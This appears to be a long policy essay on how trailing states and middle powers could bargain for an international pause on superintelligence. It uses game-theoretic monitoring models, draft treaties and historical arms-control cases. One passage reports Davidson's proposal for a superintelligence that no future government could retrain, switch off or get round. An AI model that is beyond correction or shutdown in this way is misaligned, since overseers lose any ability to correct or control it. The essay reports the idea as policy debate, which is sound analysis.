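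But threats of sabotage can also obstruct an agreement. A leader that fears sabotage has reason to hide and protect its projects, while a treaty would require it to open them to inspectors. A list of data centres drawn up for inspectors would also be useful to an attacker. A near rival that is confident it can sabotage the leader may demand better terms, such as permission to catch up before stopping. An actual attack, especially one based on a mistake, could end the talks.

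The threat of sabotage probably helps a trailing state most before anyone carries it out, while the leader still thinks negotiating would be easier than fortifying. The trailing state would also benefit from saying clearly that the sabotage would stop if the leader stopped, because otherwise the leader has little reason to give way.

### What a middle power can trade

Most middle powers could not credibly threaten the United States with war or a sabotage campaign. Their easiest option is to support a superpower and hope it respects their independence after it wins, which critics call the "Vassal's Wager". This appeals to a government that trusts Washington, but an ally has almost no influence over whether the race ends in catastrophe. The commitment problem also applies to allies, because the superpower may no longer need them once it has superintelligence.

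Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, proposes that middle powers bargain while they still have leverage. He mainly means democracies that matter to the AI industry, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States needs their chips and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. In return, he says they should insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

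Trailing states could strengthen their position by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and using AI so widely that those companies would lose a great deal by cutting them off. They should also remain willing to supply China instead, because a threat to withhold supplies is not credible without another buyer. Davidson admits that this is well outside what governments would consider today.

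Davidson thinks access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers economically important. AI needs factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and trusted brands to produce much of value, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies sold similar products, competition would also keep prices down. Much of the new wealth might then go to the countries where people used AI rather than to the country that developed it.

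Under the plan, middle powers should demand a pause or a slowdown as a fallback if the United States seemed to be heading for total dominance. Davidson thinks Washington might refuse, since stopping would mean giving up a lot if it thought its AI was safe. Even if it agreed, a pause would only delay superintelligence. Middle powers should therefore also demand that American developers build superintelligence to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty.

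Such a design would solve the commitment problem by making the promise impossible to break, but only if no future American government could retrain the system, switch it off or get round it with another one. Davidson concedes that Americans might find the idea insane, and that checking the design would be more like predicting the winner of a civil war than inspecting a machine.

The chips and data centres that trailing states trade for access also help the leader finish sooner, and the leader needs its allies less as it pulls ahead. By the time these states demanded a pause, they might have little left to withhold. Davidson sees this danger and wants them to press for guarantees from the start. Getting those guarantees would also weaken their interest in a pause, because guaranteed access could easily make life under the winner tolerable enough for them to let the race continue.

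### A coalition against both superpowers

Middle powers could instead use trade to press the superpowers to stop. Under one detailed plan, without waiting for the United States or China to join, they would sign a binding agreement against developing superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying certain AI services from them. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.

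Members would impose each penalty together, so a superpower could not easily retaliate against just one of them. In extreme cases, they would treat dangerous research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence, which would bring back the problems of detection and escalation. The agreement would take effect when its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.

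The planners hope that rivalry between the superpowers would then help the coalition. If one superpower joined, the other would face sanctions from its main competitor as well as from the middle powers. China seems more likely to join first, if it fears an American victory, but it would still have to decide whether to help create rules that would bind it too.

Some middle powers have economic leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. But cutting off new supplies would not disable the chips already in American data centres. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are among the countries best able to hurt the American AI industry, but they depend on American military protection and so are among the least free to try. A superpower that thought it was close to victory might also accept even severe temporary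 losses.

Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that middle powers cannot enforce a pause. He also doubts that Beijing would agree to one while American companies were ahead, which is the opposite of what Alexander's supporter expects. He proposes that middle powers draft rules that each superpower has reason to follow whatever the other does. One would require human approval for any use of lethal force, and another would set up a direct line for crises caused by automated systems. These rules might make the race less dangerous, but the leader could still win it.

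### What middle-power governments have asked for

Middle-power governments have mostly asked for safer AI and better access to it. If the argument about trailing states is right, they should instead be the strongest supporters of a halt, because they would give up least. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI whose priorities included reducing inequality in access. The United States and Britain did not sign.

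Governments sounded more alarmed in September 2026, after AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into the software company Hugging Face. Finland and Norway led an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By its launch, twenty states, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, had signed it, along with the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before companies release models, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents, but not for a halt.

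The signatories asked UN members to explore a new institution that could help verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a meeting could trigger a pause, although the text does not specify what the states would do when they met. The signatories also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This concern could count against a pause, which would stop the leader from pulling further ahead but would also deny other countries the better models they hope to use.

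The UN meetings that week also showed how hard it would be to ask for more, since a middle power that demanded a halt would have been confronting Washington directly. Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Euronews' *Killer robots or super intelligence?* (2026) likewise contrasts Trump's refusal with other leaders' calls for cooperation. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted every country to halt the most dangerous work, especially AI that improves itself.

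The concern with access is understandable. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Companies abroad lost a service because of an American decision that their governments had no say in. Some signatories of the September appeal also have large investments to protect. The United Arab Emirates, for example, agreed in 2025 to host a huge data-centre campus with American partners.

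Six governments, including France and Canada, signed a further declaration in Paris in November, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse and loss of control. They also described advanced AI as an unprecedented source of economic, scientific and social progress, which suggests they see rules partly as a way to make people comfortable using it.

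Some members of parliament have gone much further, most visibly in Britain. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban developing, deploying and operating superintelligence. As Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

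Ministers have preferred measures that Britain can take without Washington's consent. Asked about an international approach to superintelligence, the government pointed to the AI Security Institute's work with foreign partners and to the testing network that Britain chairs (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Narayan promised stronger cyber defences and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Welsh MP Ben Lake was preparing to call for limits on superintelligence and an international agreement in a Commons debate, according to Mansfield (*Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, 2026).

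Ministers and backbenchers may differ as much because of their jobs as because of their beliefs. A backbencher can propose a ban without having to negotiate with Washington or explain the loss of a data-centre investment. Some politicians in the leading state also want a ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both Britain and the United States. Unlike fear of an American victory, fear of losing control of AI can explain support in Congress as well as in Britain.

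The September appeal gives some idea of how far a coalition against superintelligence would have to grow, although its signatories agreed to much less than joining one. Counting the whole European Union, they account for roughly a quarter of the world's economic output, enough to meet the coalition plan's first threshold. They have only about a tenth of the world's population, and adding Britain, Japan and South Korea would raise that to about an eighth. Adding India alone would take the group's share of population past 20%, as would adding Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together.

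## When the leader would agree and both sides would comply

A pause needs the leader's consent, and in September 2026 President Trump said he wanted to keep racing. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China in AI, adding, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". According to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026), he accepted that the country could have some guardrails but named none, and he blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things he said would not happen. A day earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

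TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* reports that Trump went further on Truth Social, where he dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe and wrote that a "strong and smart, (High IQ) President" was a sufficient guardrail. He thinks rules for American companies would help only their Chinese competitors, which is an argument against a unilateral pause. His remark in Ireland is more of an obstacle to a mutual pause, because a leader that expects to win would give up that victory by stopping, even if the treaty preserved its lead.

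Other American politicians were less dismissive. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted some safety measures but said the country must not "lose our edge" over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted to slow development.

### What would make the leader agree

If defeat is worth nothing, the inequality comparing a pause with a race implies that a leader with an 80% chance of winning will refuse a pause worth 0.5 unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 37.5%. A president who puts that chance at zero values the race at 0.8 and so refuses. Fear of losing control is therefore the most direct reason for a leader to agree. The AI Futures Project relies on this fear in Plan A. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes a series of alarming AI advances that convinces Washington it has no control over events while the race continues.

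A leader may also value the present balance of power more than its rivals do, because that balance favours it. If the United States valued the balance at 0.65 instead of 0.5, it would prefer a pause even at a 20% chance of catastrophe, when racing would be worth 0.64. Fear of attack could also lead it to prefer a pause. In the earlier example of preventive war, the leader did so once it thought an attack was more likely than not.

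A leader that expects its lead to shrink also has reason to bargain early. While it is ahead, it can insist that both sides halt where they are, which would leave it with better models and seven times the computing capacity. If it waited until China had nearly caught up, it would have less to bargain with. But a leader that expects its lead to grow should wait, and some Americans think their country can extend its lead. Anthropic argues that export controls have been very successful in a post describing two scenarios for 2028. In the first scenario, the United States has tightened the controls and made it harder for Chinese laboratories to copy American models.

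The two governments therefore tend to want a pause at different times. One of Plan A's authors concedes this in a reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, writing that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal and the United States would have more. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% and defeat is worth nothing, each state prefers a pause when its own chance of winning is below 62.5%. Both therefore want one only when the leader's chance is between 37.5% and 62.5%. This range widens as the danger of catastrophe grows.

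American companies may also resist a pause that would benefit their country. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of Plan A, quotes the plan's authors as expecting strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose power. Their employees may disagree. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends using the government's existing AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. A leader that doesn't want a pause now could still do this, so that it would be able to pause later if it became more worried.

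### Why inspection is hard to accept

Both sides would enter a pause with the means to break it. China would fear that the United States might use its larger stock of chips to build a lead China could not overcome. The United States would fear that a hidden Chinese project would catch up while American laboratories were paused. Tom Davidson describes a further danger in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. During a long agreement, countries accumulate chips and learn of powerful techniques that the rules forbid them to use. A country that broke the agreement could apply all those techniques at once and gain a large advantage almost immediately.

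Inspections could ease these fears, but they can also expose secrets. By Gan's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to copy or attack what they inspect, but if they see too little, each side fears that the other is cheating. When no level of inspection is both reassuring and safe, rivals may reject a treaty that would otherwise benefit both.

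This trade-off is difficult for AI because the same chips can be used to serve customers, train new models or analyse military intelligence. An inspector who examines the work closely enough to rule out secret training might also learn how a model works or what an army is using it for. The United States has more methods worth copying, so careless inspection could help rivals catch up faster, which is what Washington fears.

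China would have its own reasons to keep inspectors out. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, another critique of Plan A, suggests that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control. An international scheme could expose sensitive research, restrict military development and weaken the Communist Party's authority. China could therefore refuse to admit inspectors without planning to cheat.

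Technology could ease the trade-off. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose hardware in each data centre and analyse sensitive records in a shared facility that both sides had checked. In principle, each side could learn whether the other had obeyed the rules without seeing its work or records.

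Much of this equipment does not exist yet. According to the second critique, Plan A's own assessment is that essential work on physical inspection and on preventing leaks has not started or is behind schedule. Each side would also have to trust the monitoring hardware and the other side's initial declaration of its chips, and a country that doubted either could reasonably refuse to stop.

### How much monitoring deters cheating

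Gan's monitoring game models whether two countries would pay for enough inspection to make both comply with a pause. They first agree on a level of monitoring and pay for it, and each then decides whether to pause or advance in secret. If only one advances, inspectors may discover it in time for the other to restart. The table gives each country's payoff before monitoring costs, with the leader's first.

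| | Trailing state pauses | Trailing state advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan builds these payoffs from a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for complete control over what follows. The countries expect to share control equally if both pause or both race, so survival is worth 3 to each in either case. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, and a mutual race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8, or 1.0. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

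Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make about a secret programme, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that a cheat escapes discovery throughout the window is e^(−*mw*). An undiscovered cheat gets 3.2. If inspectors discover the programme, the other side restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating is therefore worth

1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*)

A country keeps its promise if its expected payoff from cheating is no more than the 2.5 it gets from cooperating. Its chance of escaping detection must therefore be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%, which requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, the minimum *m* is about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to discover a secret programme and would have only a 32% chance of discovering it within the window. That is enough to deter cheating because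 a country that is caught loses the large gains from cooperation.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The most monitoring they will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The minimum needed to deter cheating equals this maximum when the window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, deterring cheating would take more monitoring than the countries would accept, so no agreement would be possible.

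A government might want better protection than the minimum level of monitoring provides, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% with a 12-month window would require about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either side would pay for. Gan's minimum is enough against a rival that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but a leader that feared a reckless rival, or had misjudged the rewards of cheating, would find it much less reassuring.

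Gan's inspection cost of 27 covers resources but not the harm from exposed secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman identified. An agreement cannot begin if the total cost exceeds 47, so a country would refuse if exposing its secrets harmed it by more than about 74% of the inspection cost. Gan had no evidence for choosing 27, so nobody knows whether real governments are near that limit.

### Why time runs out

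Chips continue to accumulate during the pause, so the trailing state needs less time to catch up even though the gap in models stays the same. In Gan's main example, that catch-up time is also how long the leader has to respond to a Chinese breakout.

| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time in months | Minimum findings a month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
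| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 neither side would pay for the monitoring that cooperation needed. In this example, cooperation is possible only until month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months. An inspection system that was adequate when the countries signed could therefore fail two years later, even if nobody had cheated. For example, if inspectors took ten months to find a programme that began in month 12, they would find it after the trailing state had overtaken the leader.

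Halving the cost of monitoring lets cooperation last until month 31.8. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, so a breakout that began after month 31.8 could not succeed before the leader restarted anyway. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.8 months, which prevents an agreement from starting. If the leader needed one month to restart after a discovery, cooperation would last until month 14.8, and if it needed two, until month 10.9. These results suggest that the preparation IFP recommends could be very valuable.

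A treaty could also make cooperation last longer by requiring both countries to do the same safety research. In Gan's example, this cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the agreement more valuable and cheating less tempting. Cooperation then lasts until month 25.5. Freezing the growth of computing power would remove the time limit altogether, if the two governments could agree to it.

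The dates matter less than the way they change. Gan treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the model an overtaken leader can still finish first. If only finishing first mattered, a Chinese breakout would not be decisive. The game also keeps the leader's window for a successful breakout at 12 months. If that window shrank as chips accumulated, China's fear of American cheating could bring the last date forward to month 12.4.

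### When the rivals are closer

A trailing state that relies less on copying is harder to restrain because it catches up sooner. Gan keeps the trailing state six months behind and varies how much of its progress comes from copying.

| Share of progress from copying | Own research pace compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
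| 81% | 13% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 100% | 4.4 | Never |

If China's own research runs at 37% of the American pace, as its share of chips suggests, interpolating between Gan's cases gives an agreement that lasts only about four months. Deterring a trailing state with as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the one in the main example. But at half the baseline cost, an agreement could at least begin even with that state.

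If the countries have equally good models, a country that cheats by secretly advancing takes the lead immediately. Whether an agreement can last then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation cannot begin. This is a problem for the earlier bargaining range, because the leader is most willing to pause when it is unsure of winning, but a close rival leaves it little time to respond to cheating.

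### When the trailing state is too weak

Gan's main example also assumes that each country expects half of the control after a race. If the leader expects 55%, the trailing state gains less from cooperation and is more tempted to cheat, so the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader expects 60%, it moves to month 2.9. Because a pause in this game preserves unequal shares of control, it gives a trailing state less than the pause Alexander has in mind, which denies the leader its victory.

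A much weaker trailing state cannot credibly threaten to restart the race. Suppose China expected only 20% of the control after a race and discovered that the United States was cheating. Under Gan's formulas, a renewed race would be worth 0.28 to China and continued waiting 0.6. China would therefore wait, so the United States could cheat without fear of a response. Better inspection would not help, because China would wait even if it detected the cheating. With these payoffs, a trailing state can make a credible threat only if it expects more than a third of the control. Middle powers fall far below that level.

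An extreme fear of catastrophe can undermine the leader's threat to race if its rival cheats in the same way, even though fear makes both governments more willing to sign an agreement. In Gan's scenario for the AI model, a full race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 40% in the monitoring game. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. At a milder risk of 28%, the threat is credible immediately, but the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1.

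Even when monitoring is affordable, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If China expects the United States to cheat, pausing is worth about 0.73 to China at the minimum level of monitoring, while racing is worth 1.0. Both figures exclude monitoring costs, which China has already paid. Enough monitoring therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. A treaty with adequate inspections could still fail because neither country believed the other would comply.

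### What two draft agreements offer a trailing state

Two detailed proposals treat the trailing state differently. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. The other proposal, Plan A, allows both countries to advance together after an initial pause, then pause again from 2035 to 2040.

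| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | Bans large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Raises a common ceiling on capability, then pauses near the level of top human experts |
| The leader's methods | Restricts dangerous research | Requires companies to publish their algorithms |
| Offer to China | An end to the American race for superintelligence and joint leadership of the agreement | Access to American methods and a chance to draw level |
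| Offer to middle powers | Security and access to AI for permitted uses | Access to models, data centres and a share of the wealth |
| Main response to cheating | Sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the project | Destruction of the cheat's data centres |

MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The higher limit is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1, so Chinese companies could not train models as capable as existing American ones unless methods improved greatly. The draft's ban on research is meant to prevent such improvements. China would give up its chance of catching up in exchange for protection from an American victory.

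The limit would also require inspectors to find quite small groups of chips. The equivalent of about 810 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 36 days at the speeds assumed earlier for Huawei's Horinger site. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence work and inspections to locate chips, with the United States and China each able to check compliance independently.

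Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft America would give up its technological lead and sensitive information might leak. They accept both because they think a race could cause human extinction. A leader that shared their estimate of the danger might sign, but one that thought as Trump did in September would see mostly losses. The draft gives the two superpowers the initial seats on its governing council. Middle powers would have to obey rules they did not control, though those with particular influence over AI might join the council later.

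Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends but does not predict, offers China considerably more. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. Both countries would then raise the ceiling on capability at the same rate. Alexander says China is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

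A tie that favours China is harder to justify in Washington. Even if Plan A removed all risk of catastrophe, an equal chance of eventual victory would be worth 0.5 to the leader, less than the 0.64 it gets from racing in the running example. Alexander answers that safe AI would produce enough wealth to satisfy everyone. That could be true, since a prosperous enough tie might be worth more than 0.64. But a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rival would not value its rival's new wealth in the same way.

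*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* mainly objects that Washington and Beijing may not accept the same terms. Beijing would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would probably refuse to grant them. If the treaty instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as a way to contain China. Inspectors could check whether both countries were complying, but that wouldn't resolve their disagreement over the terms.

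Plan A offers an answer to the problem of the weak trailing state. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would also need regular electronic permission from China to keep working. If the United States cheated, China could disable the chips without winning a race. This would give China a credible response to cheating, which it lacks in Gan's game when it expects little control after a race.

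The arrangement would also create new reasons for conflict. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a missile launch is much easier to recognise than a dangerous advance in AI, so each side might act on a disputed warning. If the American economy depended more on AI chips than China's did, Beijing might gain by destroying both countries' computing power. The critique also objects that Plan A has no settled procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents argue about a new training method until China agrees to forbid it.

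Plan A estimates a 3% to 15% chance that something like it will happen, according to the critique that stresses political feasibility. Plan A also estimates a 48% chance that such an agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The critique favours starting with smaller measures, such as notifications, limited access to civilian data centres and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. Export-control relief would especially appeal to China because it is short of chips, but more chips would also give the United States less time to respond to a breakout.

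## Arms control between unequal rivals, 1898 to 1987

Great powers have often bargained over weapons while one of them was ahead, so past negotiations provide some evidence of what trailing states want from a limit. The cases are few, and most governments had several motives. It helps to compare the cases by whether the trailing state expected to catch up or fall further behind, whether the limit would remove the leader's advantage or preserve it, and whether anyone could check compliance.

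Arithmetic connects the first two questions. Suppose a trailing navy has 10 battleships and the leader has 16, making it 62.5% as large. If it builds three a year and the leader builds four, it will be 69% as large after five years. If it builds two and the leader builds five, it will be 49% as large. A halt in construction helps the trailing navy if it is building less than 62.5% as fast as the leader, and hurts it if it is building faster than that.

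### Russia and the guns it did not want to buy

In August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, astonished the ambassadors in St Petersburg by inviting their governments to a conference on halting the growth of armaments. Tsar Nicholas II's circular, translated in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, warned that the cost of armaments was threatening "the very roots of public prosperity". That cost weighed more heavily on Russia than on Germany or Austria-Hungary because Russia was also trying to modernise its industry. The historian Geoffrey Best writes in *Peace conferences and the century of total war* that Russia also hoped to avoid having to match the new artillery Austria was giving its army.

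E. J. Dillon, a journalist and friend of the Russian finance minister Sergei Witte, gave an inside account in a 1918 book republished by Project Gutenberg. In his version, Austria and Russia had both fallen behind Germany and France, and the Russian war minister, Kuropatkin, suggested that neither should buy the new guns, since if both did, they would be poorer and the balance between them would stay the same. Witte thought Austria would suspect a trick. It might decide that Russia was nearly bankrupt and try to make Russia spend more, or that Russia was saving money for a secret attack. He proposed making the offer to every country instead.

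Dillon concludes that Russia wanted to deceive Austria and gain an advantage over its enemies. That seems too harsh, since Kuropatkin's plan would have spared both sides the same expense. Dillon also relied heavily on Witte, whom his account portrays very favourably. Best thinks the Tsar's motives were mixed. Hucker (2015), in *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy*, gives more weight to a book by the railway magnate Ivan Bloch, who predicted that a modern war would ruin every country that fought it. If so, Russia feared both falling behind and a shared disaster, the two motives that a trailing state might have for an AI pause.

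Other governments took the proposal as a sign of weakness. Kaiser Wilhelm II said Russia could no longer afford to keep pace, and Britain's War Office wanted to be sure that the conference was not a ruse to weaken the British navy. The Spectator thought Austria had the most to gain from a freeze, but reported in January 1899 that Austrian newspapers called the idea impractical. One Viennese paper reasoned that Russia must be expecting a war, much as Witte had feared. A trailing state that proposes a halt to AI development may likewise convince the leader that it is winning and should keep going, a risk that formal models of the AI race mostly leave out.

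At the 1899 Hague conference, Russia proposed a five-year freeze on military budgets and peacetime troop numbers, excluding colonial troops (reproduced in Wehberg, *Limitation of Armaments*). Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff replied for Germany that its law already required the army to grow until 1902 or 1903. He added that troop numbers meant little by themselves, because an army's strength also depended on its railways, fortresses and length of service. The Russian plan would not have limited any of these.

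Baron Bildt, who represented Sweden and Norway, objected that the plan made no distinction between armies that were already modern and armies still being modernised, such as his own. A freeze would have suited a great power short of money, but not a small one halfway through catching up. Russia itself proposed a three-year cap on naval budgets but expected to set its own cap about 10% above its current spending.

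Nobody worked out how to verify the proposed limits. A Dutch delegate said it would insult states to suppose they could break their word, and the senior German delegate agreed. The delegates declared limits on military spending "extremely desirable" but did not adopt any.

Russia's interest in arms limits may have faded as its position changed. The Russian historian Istyagin finds that Russia opposed them in principle after its defeat by Japan in 1905, when a freeze would have left it with a shattered fleet. Wehberg, however, counts Russia among the governments that wanted to discuss limits at the second Hague conference in 1907. Austria and Russia did agree in March 1913 to cut the companies on their Galician frontier from 200 men to 150, which was already the normal size of a Russian company.

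### A holiday refused and a ratio accepted

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, suggested that Britain and Germany take a "naval holiday", during which neither would start new battleships. He also spoke of keeping 16 British battleships for every 10 German ones. At that ratio, if Germany skipped three ships, Britain would skip about five, and Germany would still have 62.5% as many battleships as Britain.

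Germany announced a naval expansion four days later. According to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial*, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had wanted to go further and build three battleships a year instead of two, but the chancellor and the ambassador in London warned against it. If Britain kept to its ratio, extra German ships would only lead to more British ones, so a holiday would have saved Germany money without weakening its relative position. Refusing made military sense only if Germany expected Britain to tire of paying for more ships.

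Germans also doubted that the holiday would affect both sides equally. In March 1913 the Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* reported an argument from the Berlin press that British shipyards would use the time to clear their backlog, while German yards, already short of work, would have to close. When Churchill renewed the offer later that year, it met indifference and some indignation in Berlin, according to a report in Papers Past's *A Naval Holiday*.

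Fear of cheating does not explain the refusal very well. Battleships took years to build in large shipyards, so each side could have counted the other's new ships fairly easily.

The British government was also divided, so Germany never had to answer an offer that the whole government supported. According to an essay from the International Churchill Society (2015), the Conservatives, much of the press and the officials who ran foreign policy opposed the naval holiday. Some of those officials suspected Germany of trying to separate Britain from its friends. In May 1913 the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, set out reasons why Churchill should not meet Tirpitz (Grey 1913). The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that probably only Churchill took the holiday seriously, but the German ambassador told Berlin that Churchill meant it.

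Nine years later, Japan accepted a slightly smaller share than Germany would have had. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the United States proposed that Japan keep three tons of battleships and battlecruisers for every five American and five British. Japanese planners had calculated that they needed 70% of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had reached about the same figure, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, so they insisted on 60%.

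The Japanese naval minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60% despite strong protests from his own officers because he wanted good relations with Washington and healthier public finances. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw an advantage in making the Americans shrink their fleet. In battleship numbers alone, a fixed 60% was attractive if Japan could otherwise expect to build less than 60% as fast as the United States, which was reasonable to expect given how much richer the United States was.

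In return, Kato obtained a ban on further fortification of various Pacific islands, including American ones, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes. The United States kept its larger navy, but without strong bases nearby, its fleet would have found it harder to fight close to Japan. This made up for some of the ships Japan had agreed not to have.

Opposition in the Japanese navy grew. In 1930 Japan again accepted 60% of American tonnage, this time in heavy cruisers, and about 70% in smaller warships overall, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. The chief of the naval staff tried to persuade the emperor to block the treaty. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents* reports that after Japan seized Manchuria, the United States warned that it might no longer observe the ban on fortifications. In December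 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later.

Japan had not caught up by then, but its leaders wanted more in China than the existing balance of power allowed. The ministers who had been willing to overrule the admirals were also losing influence. Even if a trailing state has good reasons to accept second place, a later government may refuse to.

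### Who gives up the bomb first

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was working hard to build its own. The American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control dangerous atomic work everywhere. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the Americans had deliberately left enforcement out of an earlier draft to avoid suggesting mistrust. Baruch insisted that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

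Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, and only then consider how to check compliance. They would have three months after ratification to destroy the weapons, according to an American government summary in ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. Each country would punish violators within its own borders, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*.

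Each plan suited the country that proposed it. Baruch's would have sent inspectors into the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs. Even after disposing of them, the Americans would have known how to make more, so they could have resumed production faster than the Soviet Union if the agreement collapsed. Gromyko's would have ended the American advantage within months, while the Soviet project could have continued in secret.

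The American ambassador in Moscow called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram of 26 June, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946). He said it obscured the basic issue, inspection, and worried that it would win the Soviet Union moral leadership on the subject. He suggested that Washington respond by offering to discuss control of all weapons.

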